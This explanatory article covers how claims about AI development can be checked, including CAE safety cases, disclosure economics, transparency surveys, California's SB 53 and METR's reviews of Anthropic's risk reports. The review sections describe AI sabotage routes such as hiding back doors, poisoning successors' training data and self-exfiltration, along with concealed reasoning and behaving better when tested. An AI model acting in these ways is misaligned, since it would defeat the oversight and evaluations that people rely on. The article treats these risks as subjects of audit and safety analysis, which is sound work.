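# Verifiable claims about AI development and the limits of developers' own documentation

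## What makes a claim about AI development verifiable

AI companies often claim publicly that they tested a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, that they keep users' data private, or that they would hold back a system they judged unsafe. Governments, customers and rival companies rely on these claims, usually with no way of checking them. Researchers who work on verifiable claims look for ways to make checking possible, and they borrow from auditing, computer security, cryptography and the engineering of aircraft and nuclear plants. Much of their vocabulary comes from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report by Brundage, Avin and several dozen co-authors from AI companies, universities and policy institutes.

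By 2020, more than 80 AI organisations, including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, had published principles that they promised to follow. "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) saw some value in this, because a published principle gives others a standard by which to judge the company. But the principles were not binding, it was often unclear what anyone should do differently because of them, and outsiders could rarely see enough to tell whether a company was following them. Critics had begun to speak of "ethics washing". The paper compared the situation with flying, where passengers trust an aircraft because of the technologies, laws and institutions around it rather than the manufacturer's publicity about safety. It noted that recent crashes had shown that even these safeguards can fail.

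### The definition

Brundage and colleagues defined verifiable claims as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on how likely the statements are to be true. So a claim has to be precise enough that some possible finding would count against it, and there has to be evidence that could change a reasonable person's confidence in it. The typical developer promises they list vary in how well they meet this standard. "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" meets it reasonably well, since a log showing that engineers used the data for something else would refute it. A promise to act in line with society's interests does not, because it is hard to say what finding would confirm or refute it.

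The 2020 report *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* calls a claim verifiable if evidence can show it to be likely or unlikely. This is a looser sense of "verify" than the one computer scientists often use. In formal verification, an engineer proves mathematically that a program or chip has a stated property, and the result is certain as long as the proof's assumptions hold. In 2020, such methods were in their infancy for machine-learning models. Better methods would still need an exact statement of the property, and nobody has one for "harmless".

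The 2020 report's definition, read literally, would include a claim that only the company's own staff could test. The report's stated scope rules this out, since it covers the ability of other parties to assess what developers say. A developer's score on a safety test is an evaluation, meaning a measurement of some property of the system, and the developer can publish it without anyone verifying it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true, for instance that the score came from the model and the conditions the developer named.

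"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) also gives a competitive reason for such checks. A company that cannot tell whether its rivals are cutting corners has some reason to do the same.

### Ten mechanisms

The report's practical core is a set of ten "mechanisms", its term for any process that produces evidence about a developer's behaviour. The report groups them by whether they bear on the institutions, software or hardware of AI development.

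| Group | Mechanism | Problem | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Third-party audits | Outsiders cannot see into the development process, so they cannot check a developer's claims | A coalition of interested parties should create a task force on how to conduct and fund audits |
| Institutions | Red-team exercises, in which people attack a system to find its flaws | Developers struggle to foresee the limits and risks that a malicious user might exploit | Developers should run these exercises and share good practice and tools |
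| Institutions | Bias and safety bounties | Unaffiliated people have little incentive, and no formal channel, to report flaws | Developers should pilot payments for such reports |
| Institutions | Sharing of AI incidents | Developers seldom publish cases of harmful or unexpected behaviour, because going first is costly | Developers should share more, including through joint channels |
| Software | Audit trails | AI systems lack traceable logs of their design, development and operation | Standards bodies should work with academia and industry on requirements for safety-critical uses |
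| Software | Interpretability, research that explains how a model reaches its outputs | Claims about opaque systems are hard to check, and researchers disagree on what "interpretable" means | Developers and funders should support research that serves risk assessment and auditing |
| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Standards for judging new techniques are lacking, and most developers lack the skills to apply them | Developers should build, share and use tools with common measures of performance |
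| Hardware | Secure hardware | Protected zones that shield data and code exist on ordinary chips, but not on specialised AI chips | Industry and academia should develop security features for AI chips, or agree on best practice |
| Hardware | High-precision measurement of computing power | Without a standard way of counting, voluntary figures are hard to compare or check | One or more laboratories should account for a single project in great detail |
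| Hardware | Computing power for academics | Academics cannot afford to test industry's claims about very large systems | Governments should substantially increase funding for it |

Some of these mechanisms, such as secure hardware, help a developer back up its own claims, while others, such as bounties and computing power for universities, help outsiders contest them. The mechanisms can also support one another. For example, an auditor with good figures on computing power could notice that a company owns far more of it than its declared projects used, and ask what the rest was for.

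Most of the recommendations ask developers to act voluntarily. Two of the five lead authors, Miles Brundage and Gretchen Krueger, worked at OpenAI at the time, which may be relevant. The paper nonetheless argues that voluntary action would not be enough, and that regulation would be needed to make developers produce evidence on important claims.

"Not all important claims admit verification," reads a footnote on the report's first page. The conclusion explains that narrow properties are easier to check than general ones, but the public mostly cares about the general ones. For example, it is easier to confirm a model's performance on one safety metric than to confirm that the model is safe. Nobody has to check a claim just because it is checkable, and in the report's view consumers should not carry that burden. Even exposing a false claim may change nothing if the people it harms lack the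 power to force a correction. And a developer whose every claim survived scrutiny could still hold bad values, ignore the communities its products affect, or offer no redress to people it has hurt.

Laws could help with unchecked claims and powerless victims. The tension between making a claim checkable and keeping it general looks harder to resolve, because narrowing a broad claim always leaves something out. The earlier paper's caution about unchecked claims has held up well so far. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*, which also has Brundage as its first author, still described AI systems as subject to less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains.

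### Models, access and documents

Whether an outsider can check a claim about an AI model depends on what they can see, such as the model's weights or its activations. A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers that a computer combines with an input to produce an output. Training adjusts those numbers until the outputs are good, and the adjusted numbers are the model's weights, which stay the same from one question to the next. When a user types a question, the network calculates further numbers, layer after layer, on the way to its answer. These numbers are called activations, and they depend on the question.

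Someone with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, roughly as an ordinary customer can. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, contrast this with white-box access, which lets a person examine the weights and activations, run experiments on them, and fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples). Grey-box access gives a partial view, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access to things like source code, training data and internal test results. White-box access does not replace this, because an auditor cannot tell from the weights how the developer tested the model.

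The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* includes training data in white-box access, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes white-box access as typically excluding it. The narrower sense, which covers weights, activations and the freedom to experiment on them, is more useful because a company may give an auditor access to its model but not its records. The 2024 paper also argues that every audit should have at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the system being audited.

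Developers also write documents about their models. The first kind was the model card, which *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), by Mitchell and colleagues, proposed as a short standard summary that would let people compare models on fairness and inclusion as well as accuracy, and let policymakers see how a model might fail people. The original template, whose nine sections *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists, covers, in order, the model and its purpose, its training data and test results, ethical questions, and warnings and advice. It predates today's general-purpose models and, as *EvalCards* (2025) points out, has no dedicated place for safety evaluations. A system card describes the whole product, including the filters and other software around the model, though in practice companies use the two names almost interchangeably. A risk report argues, with evidence, for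 a conclusion about how much danger the developer's models pose. In all of these documents, the developer chooses what to include.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers in other fields have long had to persuade sceptical outsiders that something dangerous is under control. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The 2020 report adopted a scheme from this tradition called claims, arguments and evidence (CAE), which Adelard, one of the authors' employers, had developed.

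A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* gives the example "System X is adequately safe during the shut down phase of operation". Claims and their subclaims form a tree with evidence at the bottom, such as a reliability analysis of the hardware, a test result or a design document. An argument explains why the evidence or subclaims support the larger claim. For example, one can argue that a plant is safe because each of its subsystems is. A claim that the writer asserts without support is an assumption and should be labeled as one.

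Only a few kinds of step connect one level of claims to the next. A writer can make a vague claim concrete, break it into parts, replace a claim about one thing with a claim about something equivalent, calculate one quantity from others, or attach evidence directly. Claims can also include numbers. A technical note on a recent version of the method, co-written by John Rushby (2024), gives the example of a probability of failure below 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000.

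When a claim is laid out this way, critics know where to look for errors, because a wrong conclusion means that some piece of evidence is bad, some assumption is false or some step does not follow. Newer versions of the method also record "defeaters", considerations that would undo a claim. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses defeaters in a trial safety case for a coding agent. Its top-level claim is only that someone could make a case for deploying the agent safely once the specified controls exist and the evidence meets its objectives, not that the agent is safe to deploy now.

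A well-structured assurance case can still rest on worthless evidence. The international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering*, specifies what parts a case must have but expressly sets no requirements for the quality of their contents.

### A worked example

If the developer of a small coding assistant announces that "our model is safe", no evidence an outsider could find would settle the claim, because it doesn't specify which dangers it covers or in what setting. A more concrete version would address one danger, such as criminals using the model to break into computer systems, and make separate claims about what the public product does, what the underlying model could do, and what the company did before release.

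The claim about the product might be that it helps with fewer than one in 1,000 requests for such an attack. An outsider can largely check this with black-box access, by writing requests, keeping them secret from the developer, sending them and counting the failures. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failure in 3,000 independent requests would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so seeing none is fairly strong evidence that the rate is lower. A claim of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 requests. This calculation assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, but a criminal will keep rewording a request until something works. Casper and colleagues warn that black-box tests are unreliable at catching failures of this kind, and that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers on them without fixing the flaw. The outsider also needs some assurance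 that customers use the version being tested, which is a substitution step in the CAE sense.

The developer might claim that the underlying model cannot carry out a break-in unaided, even with its safeguards removed. Researchers who work on AI safety cases call this an inability argument, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes an existing CAE template for making one about cyberattacks. Refusals do not prove inability, because a model may decline to do something it can do. The outsider needs a version without the filters, and preferably white-box access, to fine-tune the model and look for abilities that ordinary questions do not bring out. The evidence should also include a record of how hard the testers tried, because a weak attempt can miss an ability the model has.

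A claim about a developer's conduct might be that it ran every test in its published safety policy on the final version of the model and had all the results before it approved the release. Access to the model doesn't help an outsider check this. They would need dated logs, full results including the bad ones, a record linking the tests to the released version, and probably interviews with the staff involved. The hard part is knowing that these records are complete, since a company could provide authentic logs of ten tests and leave out an eleventh. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this the completeness problem.

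Even with all of this, a critic could accept the three narrower claims and still deny that the model is safe. The critic would only have to name a danger that the division left out, such as a thief copying the weights and running the model without safeguards.

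## What a developer's own documents can prove by themselves

Suppose the developer of that coding assistant publishes a model card whose only sentence on safety is "We tested the model thoroughly and found no unacceptable risk." How much this should change the mind of a reader with no other evidence depends on how often a careless developer would write the same sentence. Say the reader thinks that 60% of developers are careful, and that every careful developer would write it. If every careless developer would write it too, the reader should still put the chance that this developer is careful at 60%. If only half of the careless ones would, the chance rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 75%. But the sentence is as easy for a careless developer to write as for a careful one, so if nobody can check it, both will probably write it and the reader will learn nothing from it.

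Economists call a message like this cheap talk, because the sender gives up nothing to send it and the receiver cannot verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much a receiver can still learn from one. In its model, a well-informed sender reports to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. The sender divides the range of possible facts into bands and reveals only which band the truth falls in. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything and be believed if both sides want the same thing, but the messages carry no information if their interests are directly opposed. Between these extremes, according to the summary in *The Confidence Game* (2026), messages carry less information as the two sides' aims diverge.

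Suppose a model's risk lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The reader wants to be exactly as cautious as the risk warrants, but the developer wants the reader to be 0.1 less cautious than that. The developer can then credibly use two words, "low" for any risk under 0.7 and "high" for anything above. A reader who hears "low" settles on a caution of 0.35, the midpoint of that range, and one who hears "high" settles on 0.85. A developer whose model's risk is exactly 0.7 wants a caution of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either word. A finer scale would not be credible, because developers would understate the risk. If the developer wants the reader to be less cautious by b, the boundary is at 0.5 + 2b. Once b reaches 0.25, "low" covers every possible risk, so the reader learns nothing from it.

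AI developers share some interests with their readers, since a disaster would hurt them too, so their unverified statements probably carry some information. But a company racing to sell a product also wants its readers to worry less than they should, and outsiders don't know how far the company's interests differ from their own.

### When silence counts against a developer

Two other economists, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, changed one assumption in 1981. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) describes their models as ones in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Receivers can therefore draw conclusions from the sender's silence.

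In a simple example, every developer has run the same safety test and scored from 1 to 10, each score is equally common, and anyone can confirm a published score. If nobody published, customers would assume the average, 5.5, so developers with a 6 or more would publish. Customers would then know that the rest scored between 1 and 5, an average of 3, so developers with a 4 or a 5 would publish too. The average among the rest would then be 2, so developers with a 3 would publish, followed by those with a 2. Only developers with a 1 would stay silent, and customers could infer their score. Economists call this the unravelling argument. If it held for AI, leaving cyberattacks out of a model card would be as damning as reporting a bad result.

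The argument that suspicion of silence will force developers to publish their test results mostly doesn't hold, partly because customers don't know whether a silent developer has a result to hide. Suppose half of developers never ran the test and can't prove that they didn't. Customers must then allow that a silent developer may be untested and of average quality. Developers that scored 5 or above publish, and those that scored 1 to 4 don't. Customers treat any silent developer as roughly a 4.6, which helps the developer with the worst score most.

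Publishing also has drawbacks unrelated to quality. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that reporting risks could expose them to claims from customers those risks harm. A developer with good results might therefore stay silent on its lawyers' advice. *Silence is Safest* (2018), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, adds that a company disclosing information may not know what its audience wants. For instance, a high refusal rate may please a regulator and annoy a programmer, so it isn't clearly good news.

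The argument also works only if readers penalize developers for withholding information. In a laboratory experiment, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, participants disclosed favourable private information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to respond, and their expectations were correct on average. Real markets don't seem much stricter about this. Among AI models that anyone can download, popularity explains less than 1% of the variation in how thoroughly developers document safety and governance, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies Grossman and Milgrom's argument to the answers that AI products give, and similarly concludes that a company can win more use through signs of trustworthiness,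 such as fluency and confidence, than by making its answers easier to check.

Finally, the unravelling argument assumes that developers cannot lie about what they publish. If outsiders cannot rerun a test, its published score is no more credible than any other unverified claim.

### What developers leave out

Several research teams have counted what developers' documents contain. The largest count, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It used an October 2022 snapshot of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 had a model card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The team used a keyword search to identify which standard sections each card filled in. Some 74.3% of the cards described training, but only 17.4% discussed limitations and 15.4% reported an evaluation. Among the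 100 most downloaded models, the figures were 39% for limitations and 47% for evaluation.

The team also ran an experiment in which one member wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Weekly downloads of these models rose moderately compared with a control group of 92 similar models. This gives developers some incentive to write detailed cards, but careless developers could also spend 40 minutes on one, so a detailed card is weak evidence of careful development.

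Model cards still seem to cover technical details more often than safety. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face model cards and found that more than 90% covered the model's architecture, performance measures and computing needs, while fewer than half covered several categories that matter for safety.

Wan and colleagues scored 13 large companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of disclosure, on topics ranging from training data to how the company handles misuse. Two people scored each item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time, and each company could then contest its result. The average was 40.69 out of 100, with IBM at 95 and both xAI and Midjourney at 14. The average a year earlier was 58, but the two are hard to compare because only 9 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made some of the others stricter. The number of companies that submitted their own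 reports also fell, from 14 to 7. Still, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation in 2024 but not in 2025.

The counts for individual items show how much more companies tell their readers than they let them check.

| What the company published about its main model | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for rerunning the capability tests | 2 |
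| Overlap between the training data and the test questions | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, by the time of release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for rerunning the risk tests | 1 |
| Measurements of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for rerunning the safeguard tests | 0 |

A model can score well on a test by reproducing memorized answers if the test questions were in its training data. Since no company measured and published this overlap, readers cannot tell how much of any capability score reflects ability.

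There is some sign of unravelling at the bottom of the scale. The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little to gain from a high one.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked at promises instead. Sixteen companies had signed up to eight commitments that the White House secured from 2023 onwards, on matters such as testing models before release and protecting their weights from theft. The team turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53.3%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%. On protecting weights, 11 of the 16 scored zero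 and the average was about 17%. (One passage of the paper prints 22.9%, but the company scores don't support it.)

The study mainly measures how much an outsider could confirm from the companies' own publications, so 53% is not the share of promises they kept. A zero means that the team found no adequate public evidence, and the companies had promised to publish evidence for only one of the eight commitments. Some high scores also say little about whether companies kept their promises. The average for watermarking and tracing audio and images was 92.2%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically.

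A later result suggests that some of the companies that disclosed nothing had protections they didn't report. Wan and colleagues found that 8 of the 13 companies they studied disclosed how they protect their weights, and they attribute part of the improvement to new disclosures that their index prompted. The two studies cover different companies, and some may have tightened their security in the meantime, but the earlier zeros do not prove that the weights were unprotected.

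All of these surveys measure how complete the documents are, but not whether they are true or whether the tests behind them were any good. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for standard summaries of AI test results, warns that developers may present a high completeness score as if it showed good testing, which it calls "safetywashing".

### When a false claim pays

Even if readers cannot check a claim, the fear of exposure may keep a developer honest. Let G be what the developer gains from a false claim that nobody exposes, L what it loses if someone does, and q the probability of exposure. The average gain from lying is (1 − q)G − qL, which is positive only when q is below G/(G + L). If G is 10 and L is 40, the threshold is 0.2, so a developer that cares only about money will lie if it expects a 10% chance of exposure but not if it expects a 25% chance. Lowering the threshold to 0.05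 would require L to be 19 times G.

This version assumes that a developer loses the gain from lying if it is exposed. Often it keeps the gain, because it may already have closed a funding round or won a contract. If the developer keeps G even when exposed, lying yields G − qL on average, and the threshold becomes G/L, or 0.25 in the example. If L is smaller than G, even certain exposure won't deter it.

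California law sets a figure for part of L. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, according to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). For developers with annual revenue above $500 million, the penalty is at most $1 million per violation (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, 2025). Amendments had reduced this cap from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

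If the fine is the only loss, the threshold for a false claim worth $10 million is 10/20, or 50%, under the original cap and 10/11, or about 91%, under the enacted one. If the company keeps the $10 million, no chance of exposure is high enough under the enacted cap. L may be larger than the fine for one violation, because customers may leave and several false statements may count as several violations. But with a cap this low, the publicity of an official finding probably deters companies more than the fine does. Under the Act, only the state's Attorney General can sue over a false statement, according to a client alert in the National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

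Having a named executive sign the document, as chief executives of companies listed in the United States do with financial reports, increases the pressure to be accurate without a larger fine. The company gets most of the gain (G) from a false statement, but the signatory personally bears part of the loss (L) and so has less reason to approve it.

What raises q depends on the claim. Published code and prompts help with claims about a released model, since anyone can rerun the test and compare the results. They don't help if the developer has prepared its model for that particular test. Miles Brundage, who now runs an institute that promotes independent AI audits, discussed this as the "Volkswagen problem" in a podcast with Alan Rozenshtein, *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors* (2026). Volkswagen's diesel engines detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them.

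Claims about conduct are different, because often only employees know the truth. Suppose 20 employees know a claim is false, and each independently has a 1% chance of speaking out. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Adding an independent 5% chance that an incriminating document leaks raises q to 22%, just above the 20% threshold. In practice the chances are not independent, since colleagues have the same contracts and managers and own stock in the same company. SB 53 forbids companies to retaliate against certain employees who report dangers and lets those employees sue, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Leaks can work without legal protection, but outsiders must first establish that the document is genuine.

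Illinois has gone further with a July 2026 law that bans material misrepresentation about catastrophic risk starting in 2027. The law also requires yearly independent audits of the largest developers starting in 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). How much an audit raises q depends on what the auditor can see and who pays for it.

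### Four ways a document can mislead

The formula describes a developer that knows the truth and is deciding whether to lie, but a document can also mislead readers without containing a lie.

The clearest case is a false statement, such as a developer claiming it tested the final version of its model when it tested only an earlier one. Laws like California's target such false statements.

Selective reporting is harder to catch because each published sentence is true. If the coding assistant helps with one in 1,000 requests for an attack, a test of 1,000 requests will still show no failures about 37% of the time. A developer that runs the test five times and publishes the best run has about a 90% chance of publishing a clean result. Rerunning the published test may not expose this, since the rerun will quite often come out clean too. An outsider would need to know how many tests the developer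 ran. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise the results of the risk assessments they carry out under their published frameworks, but each developer writes its own framework and so has considerable control over which tests count.

A vaguely worded document may contain nothing that can be refuted. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* found safety sections that relied on warnings such as "may generate harmful content" without explaining how the developer tested the model or when its safeguards fail. Commitments can be just as vague. Wang and colleagues' scorers initially agreed on only 75.6% of their judgements, and the team names the commitments' ambiguity as a core reason. The commitment to protect children was loose enough that they gave Meta credit for working with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

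Penalties for false statements may even encourage companies to be vague. In the discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant judged the penalty worthwhile if the law also makes companies give enough detail about catastrophic risk. Another said that companies already have reasons to avoid the subject. Both are probably right, so what a report must contain matters at least as much as the size of the fine.

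False statements, selective reporting and vague wording are all failures of candour, in which the developer knows more than it tells. But a developer can also be sincerely wrong. It may test its model for a dangerous ability, prompt it badly, find nothing and honestly report that the ability is absent. The threat of exposure hardly affects this developer, because it believes its claim. SB 53 exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption seems sensible, since punishing honest mistakes would give companies another reason to say less, and the reasonableness requirement still puts some pressure on them to test properly. But readers of a document cannot tell an honest mistake from a lie, and the mistake can do as much damage. Finding it takes someone with different methods and access to the model, and a candid developer should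 want that check too.

### Why self-reporting is still worth having

Many facts about a model's development can come only from its developer, which is the simplest defence of self-reporting. Outsiders can send questions to a released model, but they cannot observe how much data went into it or which internal tests it failed. Wan and colleagues give the cost of development as an example, because outsiders find it very hard to estimate. IBM told them that one of its models cost about $10 million, of which $4 million went on processing data and only $2 million on the final main training run. Auditors also need the developer's own account as a starting point.

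Others can also contradict a published statement later. Nobody could have noticed AI21 Labs' retreat on training computation if it had not first published the figure. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and makes it a violation for the developer to break its own framework. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from the documents the law requires, but they must describe and justify the redactions, as far as the reason for redacting allows, and keep the full text for five years. These rules do not make a document true, but they mean that an investigator, a court or a former employee can later compare the company's words with its records.

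Readers can also learn a good deal when a developer admits a flaw. Suppose, as before, that 60% of developers are careful, and that 30% of the careful ones would publish a serious flaw they had found, against 5% of the careless ones. A reader who sees such an admission should raise their estimate that the developer is careful from 60% to 90%. The calculation fails if developers learn to confess small flaws to win trust for large claims. An admission is more convincing when it harms the developer, for example by delaying a release or losing a customer.

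## How developers' risk reports fared when outsiders checked them

Someone who has only the published document usually cannot tell whether a developer left something out or made an honest mistake, but a reader with the unredacted text and some of the evidence behind it has a much better chance. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has given this kind of access several times to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Each review gives METR's opinion of Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

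### How a review works

Anthropic wrote the first of these reports in summer 2025 and described it as practice for obligations it might later take on under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared redacted and unredacted drafts, a critique by one of its internal teams, samples of data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence it had used to decide that the model fell below one of its danger thresholds.

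METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's conclusion would depend on, and asked the company to confirm them. Anthropic answered, but METR could not publish the answers. METR followed up with written questions and interviews with key employees, on topics such as how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of the systems that monitor its models. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents the report relied on. Asking this is a sensible way to look for what the documents omit, although the answer came from the company.

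For each major claim, METR judged the adequacy of the information and the rigour of the analysis. Adequacy covered whether Anthropic had presented its evidence clearly and whether it could easily have supplied more. Rigour covered whether the reasoning supported the claim, with no more confidence than the evidence allowed. METR classed a problem as critical only if it made METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion. It recorded separately whether it agreed with each claim, because a reviewer can accept a conclusion but find the argument for it poor.

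Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered how much the company removed, whether its stated reasons were good, whether it had fairly balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether any missing passage affected METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions in the pilot were small, and Anthropic marked each one where it occurred. They concerned technical matters such as how the company filters training data, and METR thought publishing these details would have helped competitors and done little for safety.

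One set of redactions did affect METR's assessment. It concerned how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the newer Opus 4. METR asked for a summary, and the final report now includes a statement that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of how much more effective computation went into Opus 4. Readers can't see the estimate, but they know they are relying on METR's word for it.

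### Two reports on sabotage

In the pilot report, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. By sabotage it meant a model acting on its own, against its developers' intentions, and contributing to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, including a model hiding back doors in code, poisoning the training data of its successors or copying itself out of the company. It argued generally that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks longer than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and probably had no dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

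METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion and its assessment of all nine routes. Its main objection concerned the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic's judgement of how well monitoring would work relied on the model being unable to hide its reasoning. METR thought that a model might act on bad goals by something like instinct, without writing them down, especially if its training had put pressure on what it wrote. This possibility slightly lowered METR's confidence in the conclusion, but METR considered such behaviour unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4.

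Most of the other objections were minor. For example, Anthropic had taken the ease of tricking Opus 4 with hostile instructions as a sign that the model could not carry out complex plans, but METR saw almost no connection between the two. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published one listed 3 and 9 after Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. The published report was therefore better than the one Anthropic had written by itself, so Anthropic's earlier draft is the fairer sample of self-reporting without outside help.

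In March 2026, METR published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, which lets readers compare them. One covers the version dated 11 February and the other a revision METR received on 3 March. METR recommended the first review because it covers the report as originally received. Anthropic again put the risk at very low but not negligible. METR had the unredacted text and other internal material. METR (2026) says it also drew on its own measurement of the length of tasks the model can complete and on preliminary results from its own unreleased tests.

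METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the overall rating but found problems with the reasoning in several places. METR was most concerned about the alignment assessment, Anthropic's tests for unwanted behaviour. A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

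METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. METR's agreement shows that the conclusion was probably correct, but not that Anthropic had established it when it wrote the February version, before this evidence existed.

### A conclusion without adequate support

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also covered automated research and development. The worry is that a model able to do research without people could advance dangerous technologies, including AI itself, faster than anyone could make them safe. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

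METR said in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated R&D. Part of the evidence was a survey of Anthropic's staff about their use of the model. METR thought the results revealed little about the overall risk because the survey had a small sample, coarse answer options and poor framing. METR's earlier research had also found that people give poorly calibrated answers to similar surveys.

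A small survey can miss a sizeable minority, just as a short test can miss a rare failure. If, say, 18% of the company's researchers thought a model could replace a colleague, a random sample of 15 would include none of them about 5% of the time.

Anthropic had also counted one missing survey answer as a negative answer. This was probably an innocent mistake, and correcting it did not change the conclusion, but someone who had only the company's summary of the survey could not have noticed it.

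METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic had focused on whether a model could fully automate research, when AI could also be dangerous if it substantially sped up AI research while people still did part of the work. Better survey data would not have fixed this, since the argument addressed the wrong stage of automation.

METR agreed with the original report's conclusion because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model doing so since its release. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and again published reviews of both versions.

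This review is the most useful of the five for judging self-written documentation. The company's conclusion was right, as far as METR could tell, but its argument for that conclusion was inadequate. Someone who later checked only whether a catastrophe had happened would have missed this flaw.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low. Misalignment means models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic also disclosed an unreleased internal model called Model 2.

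The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from flaws the company already knows about. Anthropic acknowledged as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, the weakness METR had stressed in March. The section also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch mistakes but is not an independent check, since Claude is both the company's product and the subject of the assessment.

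In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their October review for METR as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report, without the supporting evidence that METR had received for earlier reviews. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after the company commented, but did not change their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi wrote that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

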